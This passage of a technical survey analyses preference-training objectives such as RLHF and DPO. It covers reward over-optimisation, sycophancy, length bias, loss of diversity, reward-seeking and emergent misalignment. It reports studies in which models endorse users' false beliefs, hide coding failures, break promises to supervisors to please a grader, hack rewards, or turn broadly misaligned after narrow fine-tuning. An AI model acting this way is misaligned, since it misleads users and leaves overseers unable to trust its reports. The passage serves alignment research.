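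How far a developer can usefully optimise depends on the amount of comparison data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

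For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The pattern held when random noise made 33.6% of the labels disagree with the gold ranking.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed:

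$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The researchers recommend letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 more divergence. The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy further never lowers the expected true reward. A fitted reward model has no such guarantee. Its highest scores tend to include its largest overestimates, which optimisation then selects.

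### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models diverged further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, following a curve of the same form as RLHF's. Runs that allowed more divergence did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The smallest model declined most, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

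The DPO loss and its target stay the same throughout a run, so the target alone cannot explain why a model peaks so early. The path of training explains it better. When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, and it does not determine the probability of responses that were never compared. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards predicted the win rate. This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's proof that a lower DPO loss can come with a lower win rate.

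The imitation account does not predict this pattern. If pairs come from the reference model, exact imitation can at most double any probability, so the trained model's divergence from the reference cannot exceed 0.69. DPO drifted much further in the summarisation runs of *Beyond RLHF*. The limit would be looser if the pairs came from elsewhere, but the account would still not explain why quality falls as training continues.

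*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This changes the DPO loss by adding each response's probability ratio to the logarithm of that ratio. At a beta of 0.1, reducing the loss on one pair to 0.01 purely by making the preferred response more likely would multiply its probability by about 43, compared with $10^{20}$ under DPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes the extra term as pessimism. The chi-squared version's guarantee requires data that cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's requires data that cover every policy in the class. The new loss can still approach zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because the logarithm remains.

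### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may offer no protection when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reference model gives a response with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A reward above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. A policy that gives such a response once in 1,000 times raises the average reward by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.01. If it instead gives a response with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is still at least about 10, and the divergence falls below 0.0002. If these high rewards are errors, the responses are no better than before. With a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, a gain of 10 by the same method would require a divergence of about 10.

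Two open reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails. The Starling 7B reward model's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) therefore had to add heavy-tailed errors to a reward to study their effects.

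Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering beta can raise quality indefinitely. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. Over-optimisation in current models is therefore more likely to come from errors that favour bad answers, as with D, than from heavy tails. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, which favours IPO's version of the win-rate objective because a preference probability cannot exceed 1. A policy can still exploit errors within that range.

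### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training increases it. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the RLHF optimum, the rate of endorsement changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(y),\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)\big)$$

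When beta is large, whether endorsement becomes more or less likely depends only on whether endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose B endorses a false belief in the running example, while A and C correct it. B's reward is 1, while the corrections average 0.29 because the poor correction A is much more common than the good correction C. The probability of endorsement rises from 0.300 to 0.379 at beta 1, then falls to 0.268 at beta 0.5 as C becomes the most likely answer. A few sycophantic answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect, so a change seen at one beta may not hold at another.

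The reward gap comes from labellers' choices between endorsements and corrections. Under Bradley–Terry, it equals the average log odds that labellers prefer the endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

To measure the gap in existing reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they measured the gap on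 a different model's responses. A checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model.

The density-ratio account explains how Olmo 3 could become more sycophantic from training on pairs in which a larger model's answer was always preferred to a smaller one's. If the larger model endorses false beliefs 40% of the time and the smaller one 20%, the odds of endorsement differ by a factor of 2.67. If the answers are independent and differ only in this respect, DPO at beta 1 would multiply the policy's odds of endorsement by the same factor. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested a closely related prediction by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates correlated strongly with the trained model's sycophancy. The result held for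 two base models and training pipelines.

Supervised fine-tuning may also cause sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on warmer conversations, with no preference stage, increased endorsement of users' false beliefs by about 40% across five models. Imitation can explain that result if the habit of agreeing came with the warmer style.

### Loss of variety from the target

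The usual account predicts some loss of variety, since a small beta makes the model strongly favour responses with only modestly higher rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates that at a beta of 0.001, which it describes as common, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

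If two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference model gives one of them 15 times as often, the optimum keeps that ratio at every beta. Training then removes wrong answers without evening out the right ones. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety depends on whether the target distribution has several common answers, not on the direction of the KL divergence, because a flexible policy can match such a target under either direction.

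Their remedy, MARA, changes the reward so that all answers above a reward threshold become equally likely. In the running example at beta 1, if B and C are both above the threshold, MARA raises C's reward to 2.10, and the optimum gives each answer 36.6% of the time. In their reported results, MARA improves quality and variety for both language models and models that generate chemical structures. It gains this variety by ignoring differences in reward above the threshold, including labellers' preference for C over B.

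*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward and says that the KL penalty only counteracts this effect. This fits the formula for the RLHF optimum. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a KL penalty the policy produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

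### Loss of variety from labellers' taste

Labellers can also reduce variety by favouring typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for responses that a pretrained model finds likely:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

To estimate $\alpha$, they used 6,874 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same rating for correctness. More typical responses received higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. Substituting the biased reward into the RLHF optimum gives

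$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

To isolate the effect of taste, suppose that A, B and C are equally good jokes.

| Preference for typical text | Beta | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| $\alpha = 0.57$ | 1 | 0.716 | 0.241 | 0.043 |
| $\alpha = 0.57$ | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | below 0.001 |

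A small beta reduces variety among equally good answers only if their rewards differ. Labellers' taste makes the rewards differ, and a small beta magnifies the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety can fall even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, which follows if a "perfect" reward model is one that predicts labellers' choices.

The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula, because it comes from a fit to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The estimate also depends on the scale of the helpfulness ratings. It does not prove that labellers were mistaken, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more typical.

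Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. On creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Preference training evidently narrowed the answers to ordinary requests without removing the alternatives from the network.

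Other training stages can affect output diversity more than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two model lineages, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct did so during DPO. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO made Think's answers slightly more varied. Supervised fine-tuning can also increase diversity, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can move diversity up or down towards that of the training data. Low diversity is therefore weak evidence about preference training unless someone compares the model with its version from just before that training.

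### Length and style

Labellers may choose a longer answer because it contains more useful information, but a reward model can learn to favour length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for bias towards five superficial features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models favoured the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. The study traced these biases to training data in which the features were unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected responses.

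Density ratios predict this kind of bias. Suppose long answers make up 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones, and the two responses in each pair are independent. If length is the only difference, the fitted reward is 0.81 higher for a long answer. At a beta of 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by more than 3,000. The formula does not distinguish features that labellers valued from features that merely occurred alongside those.

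A network's limited capacity can strengthen length bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit rewards in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight limit on drift relies on simple features first. This would fit the account of DPO as a projection onto a limited class of rewards.

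Correcting for length does not prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, win rates still rose and then fell as divergence increased. At low divergence, the corrected model did worse than ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one superficial feature can redirect optimisation to others that correlate with it. It cites results in which balancing the data by length, or separating length from the rest of the reward, reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where labellers preferred the longer answer.

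Length bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared scores for short and long versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, while some of the best recent ones gave them lower scores. A bias in either direction is an error when both versions are correct.

### The same error under a different loss

Let B again be the response that endorses the user's false belief. One group of labellers might prefer B to A because B serves the user better, and another because agreement is pleasant to read. If both groups make the same choices with the same probabilities, their records have the same distribution. A training method that uses only these records and the reference model will then produce the same distribution of trained models for both groups, so it can't be right for both, whatever loss it uses.

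In the example, every objective compared shifts the model in the same wrong direction, making the endorsement, B, more common. The reference model gives B with probability 0.300. At beta 1, the target probability is 0.379 for RLHF, DPO and every loss in the BPO family. It is 0.369 for fine-tuning on the preferred responses and 0.333 for the penalised win-rate objective behind IPO.

A different loss can limit the damage by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, but this also limits what the policy learns from correct labels. Random errors are less of a problem because, unlike systematic errors, they average out over many comparisons if the loss models them correctly.

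Correcting a systematic error takes information that the labels lack. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the example at beta 1, subtracting 0.35 from B's reward returns B's probability to 0.300. The correction requires a detector for responses that endorse the user's belief and a way to know that the belief is false. The researchers have not tested the correction in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Length penalties also use information from outside the labels, because a developer decides how much length should count.

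### Choices, interests and values

All the accounts in this report start from recorded choices, but a person's choice between two answers may not match their considered interests or values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. It rejects the view that aligning an AI system with one person means maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means doing the same for their combined preferences. If this objection is right, a policy could fit every comparison perfectly and still be badly aligned, even if all the comparisons came from a single labeller. Pooling different people's choices adds a further problem.

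*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different time spans. Someone may enjoy agreement now and later wish for an honest correction, and a record of the earlier choice does not settle which preference should count. Interaction with an AI system can also change what people want, so high user satisfaction does not show whether the system respected its users' preferences or reshaped them.

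One reply is that better ways of collecting preferences can narrow the gap. Labellers could check facts before choosing, or see the likely consequences of each answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people write the prompts and label the answers, since prompt writers may favour responses that repeat their own misconceptions. They conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, but they have not tested it. Such methods change the preference data, so they can correct errors that a new loss function cannot.

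Adding more labellers may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push many labellers in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the conditions add 2 units of apparent reward to the more agreeable one. Labellers then choose it 88% of the time, and two labellers agree with each other 79% of the time. Without the bias, they would agree half the time. A developer who kept only the pairs with high agreement would keep many of the biased ones.

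Better elicitation is most promising where someone can check the result. On a factual question, developers can see whether a new procedure leads labellers to choose the correct answer more often. They can't test advice about a career or a family dispute this way, and people may disagree about which conditions would reveal their considered preferences.

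## Behaviour on new prompts and the model's own aims

Even labels that expressed everyone's considered values would cover only the prompts in the dataset, and deployed models answer many others. For a prompt without comparisons, the DPO loss does not depend on how the policy answers it. RLHF can use such a prompt in its reinforcement learning stage, but the reward model then has to extrapolate. In both cases the answer depends on how a network generalises, and many networks fit the same comparisons.

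### One dataset, several policies

Suppose that the prompt in the running example is a coding request, and that each response has two features: how much it helps the user, and how good it looks to a reviewer. On this prompt the two always agree. A scores 0 on both, B scores 1 and C scores 2. A policy's implicit reward combines them:

$$s(y) = a\cdot\mathrm{help}(y) + b\cdot\mathrm{looks}(y)$$

Any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 reproduce the true reward gaps. On a new prompt, the program cannot be made to work. Response D admits this, so it scores 1 for help and 0 for looks. Response E hides the failure, so it scores 0 for help and 1 for looks. The reference model produces each response half the time, and beta is 1.

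| $a$ | $b$ | A, B, C on the training prompt | DPO loss | Probability of D on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.534 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.534 | 0.269 |

At a beta of 0.1, the first policy would almost always admit the failure and the last would almost always hide it. The policies are identical on the training prompt, so no win rate, KL divergence or density ratio measured there can distinguish them. More labels on A, B and C would not help, but labels comparing D with E would.

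The training process determines which of these policies results. If gradient descent starts from the reference model and the network represents both features equally strongly, both weights grow equally to 0.5. If the network represents looks three times as strongly as help, the gradient on the looks weight is three times as large, and each unit of that weight also has three times the effect. Looks then has nine times the influence of help, and the policy hides the failure 69% of the time. Two reference models with identical output probabilities could therefore produce different trained models from the same data.

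### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

People often infer from "training maximises reward" that the trained model seeks reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a group that includes PPO. In their simplest form, each response $y$ changes the parameters by

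$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The reward scales the update. It is not an input to the network, and the formula does not require the network to represent it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but this alone gives it no motive to press the button, because training has strengthened its handling of rubbish, not an interest in the button.

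Turner argues that selecting for policies that earn high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that mainly pursue it. Convergence theorems do not show that training produces reward-seeking policies either, since they assume far more exploration than real training involves.

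Turner originally argued that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. This step of the argument does not hold for language models, because their pretraining data already includes text about reward. In a note added in 2025, Turner accepts that RLHF may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

Other replies accept that reward-seeking isn't inevitable but consider it plausible. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reinforcement learning can favour the behaviour produced by pursuing reward, following a collection of learned habits or pursuing an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind this model, defines motivations by behaviour, so a reward-seeking motivation is one that favours actions the AI believes will lead to high reward, whatever the internal mechanism. Redwood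 Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but that the same is true of several similar goals. Selection therefore can't determine whether a model seeks reward, just as it could not fix $a$ and $b$.

Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which learning uses to change an agent, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. Reward is by definition a success metric, but whether it is also a target state is an empirical question. If a model no longer learns after deployment, only target states still guide its behaviour.

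Whether a model cares about the number that training computes can matter, even though a model that cheats on its tests causes trouble either way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. The table above gives a small example.

### A test for reward-seeking

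In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. They compared two copies because the documents might affect behaviour merely by making honesty more salient.

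The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

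On neutral matters of coding style, the model's average sensitivity to the grader across 14 evaluations also grew over the run, while its sensitivity to other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes is rewarded, but it doesn't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The definition also covers a model that pleases graders to protect some other aim. The test also doesn't force a choice between the task and the reward, because breaking the promise completes the task. One transcript, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, comes closer to showing a reward optimiser. A user asked for an odd number, stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

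*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering reward. The two may still occur together. When another group trained gpt-oss-120b to hack, the model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

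The o3 run was not preference training, so these numbers don't show how much reward-seeking RLHF produces.

### DPO without a reward signal

DPO is a useful test of the inference that a model trained to maximise reward will seek reward. Its training code computes no reward signal and no grader scores the policy's output, so there is no reward for the model to seek during training.

The implicit reward cannot fill that role. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is beta times the divergence from the reference model:

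$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A model that tried to maximise this would always give the response that the reference model gives least often, however bad that response was. In the running example with beta set to 1, it would score 2.303, while the DPO optimum scores 0.297.

DPO and RLHF have the same target when DPO's premises hold. An argument that RLHF produces reward-seeking models is therefore suspect if it relies only on the RLHF objective and not on facts about the training process, because it would apply equally to a DPO model that reached the same target.

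A model trained without a reward signal could still aim at approval. DPO could produce the policy that aims only to look good, and even supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to follow a grader. Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which favoured the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, to validate their measurement method. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each version favoured. They built the training data for this purpose, so the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can have this effect, but not that it commonly does.

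The methods differ in how such a tendency could arise by accident. In reinforcement learning, the policy may write a response that includes reasoning about the grader, and if the response scores well, the update makes that reasoning more likely. DPO on a fixed dataset directly reinforces such reasoning only if it already appears in the preferred responses. DPO on fresh samples from the policy is closer to reinforcement learning in this respect.

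### Why imitation can be harmful

Even if preference training is imitation rather than reward maximisation, it isn't necessarily safer. A model that imitates a harmful demonstrator does harm, and one that imitates someone pursuing a goal may act as though it had that goal. As with other objectives, matching the demonstrator on the training prompts doesn't determine how the model behaves on others.

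In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation in the strict sense. They trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model became misaligned on subjects unrelated to coding, and its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Training had no such effect when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for the insecure code, for example to teach a class about security.

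That last comparison matters most for the imitation account. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, and only the request differed. The researchers suggest that the model generalises the intent the assistant appears to have in the training examples. A description of the target, such as "insecure code in response to coding requests", does not specify how a network will extend the pattern to a user who says they are bored.

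The training examples need not contain anything openly harmful. Betley and colleagues asked a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences, then removed that instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The data often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from an ordinary or helpful model had almost no effect.

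The pattern also appeared in a base model trained on insecure code. That model had received no preference training, so the pattern can occur without it. These experiments do not measure how often DPO or RLHF has similar effects.

*Objective Matters* (2026) compares six fine-tuning objectives using the same data and settings, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and DPO left models most vulnerable to adversarial prompts. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss, left them least vulnerable. But ORPO's preference term used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, while supervised fine-tuning received no explicit safety signal, so the form of the loss may not explain the whole difference.

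### Predicting what spreads

The loss did not predict emergent misalignment, but a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which prompts will elicit it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 other prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far the activations for each of the other prompts were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts, then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers. Prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

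That number overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, although the pattern held across many layers. With three of the four datasets, nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended. The distance uses only prompts, so it helps predict which questions a harmful dataset will affect, but not whether a dataset is harmful, because secure and insecure code can answer the same requests.

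Li and colleagues also converted training examples between advice and code formats while keeping their content, which cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They dispute the view that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, because a model prompted to be evil shows no link between distance and harmfulness. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning has the same effect as such a prompt, but the results would still fit a persona that appears only in some contexts.

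In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for harmless alternatives that fit the narrow task equally well. They varied the learning schedule but found no run with clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions may exist, since the loss does not exclude them, but the usual training procedure did not produce them.

Stopping training early may avoid some emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it mostly appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task. But in Betley and colleagues' runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment began to rise while performance on the coding task was still improving, so stopping early would have meant worse performance on that task.

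Later training can hide the change without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but with a system prompt about coding it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which ordinary alignment training made a model safe on chat-like prompts, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. Good behaviour on the kind of prompts used in alignment training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on other kinds.

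### Safety training as divergence estimation

One account of the objective does make a prediction about the inside of the network. After safety training, models tend to represent safe and harmful prompts in separate clusters. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, explain this by arguing that alignment losses estimate a divergence between preferred and rejected responses. For KTO, the method for responses individually marked good or bad, the lowest possible loss is

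$$1 - \tfrac12\sum_y\big|p_+(y)-p_-(y)\big|$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. The sum, with its factor of one half, is the total variation distance. In the running example it is 0.258, so the lowest KTO loss is 0.742. BCO, another classification method, estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For DPO, the researchers prove only a bound.

A divergence between two sets of responses is a property of the data, and training cannot change it. To reach a conclusion about the trained model, Haldar and colleagues call a method consistent if its optimal policy has the form

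$$\pi^*(y) = \frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,h\!\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)$$

for some non-decreasing, non-constant function $h$. They prove this for KTO, BCO and KLDO, their own method, which estimates a KL divergence. They believe that it also holds for DPO but leave it unproved. When the two responses in a pair are independent, the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues supplies the missing step. The fitted reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, so $h$ raises the ratio to the power $1/\beta$, exactly as it does for BCO and KLDO. The three methods share a target on such data.

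The argument from consistency to separate clusters is weaker. Haldar and colleagues prove that a classifier built from the policy's response probabilities always distinguishes safe prompts from harmful ones. But the classifier averages over responses they select using the prompt's true safety label, which a real classifier would have to infer. The theorem also concerns output probabilities, while the clusters are in hidden activations.

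The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof. The researchers trained five models on data that paired compliant answers with refusals. They then measured how far apart the two clusters of prompts were and what share of adversarial prompts produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Distance, base model | Distance, DPO | Distance, KLDO | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
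| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 | 5.75 | 6.15% | 10.77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 3.67 | 4.42 | 21.15% | 8.08% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 | 10.13 | 5.00% | 2.88% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 5.98 | 87.69% | 1.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 9.19 | 4.62% | 0.19% |

KLDO separated the clusters in every model, as the account predicts. DPO barely separated them in Gemma and moved them slightly closer together in Mistral. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the quantity that DPO estimates, which levels off when two distributions are far apart. But if DPO and KLDO have the same target, the difference must come from how training approaches it. Across all the trained models, the correlation between cluster distance and attack success was −0.44, so separation is only a rough guide to robustness. For example, DPO made Gemma fairly resistant to attack with almost no added separation.

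The account better predicted the effect of the choice of data. It predicts more separation when the rejected responses to safe prompts are refusals rather than just worse answers. With all four methods, this change increased the distance and reduced successful attacks for Llama 3.2 1B. Separation also depends on how responses are sampled. In *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), an on-policy method separated the prompts less than an off-policy method based on the same divergence, so the divergence alone does not determine how much a network changes.

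### What DPO changes inside a network

Studies of toxicity have traced some of DPO's internal effects. Neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers respond to particular patterns of activation and, when active, each adds a fixed vector to the model's running state. Some of these vectors make toxic words more likely. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares GPT-2 before and after DPO training against toxicity. After training, small changes accumulated across the network and shifted the model's activations so that they bypassed the regions that trigger the toxic vectors.

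*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) finds no correlation between how toxic a neuron's vector is and how far DPO shifts the neuron's activation. Most shifts were small, and the paper describes them as largely random. DPO evidently did not work by selectively turning down the most toxic neurons.

Neither result follows from the DPO loss, which depends only on output probabilities. The loss would be just as low if training had produced the same probabilities by erasing the toxic vectors or switching off a few neurons. If the toxic vectors remain in the network, an unusual prompt or further fine-tuning might push the activations back into the regions that trigger them, though neither result by itself shows how easily this happens.
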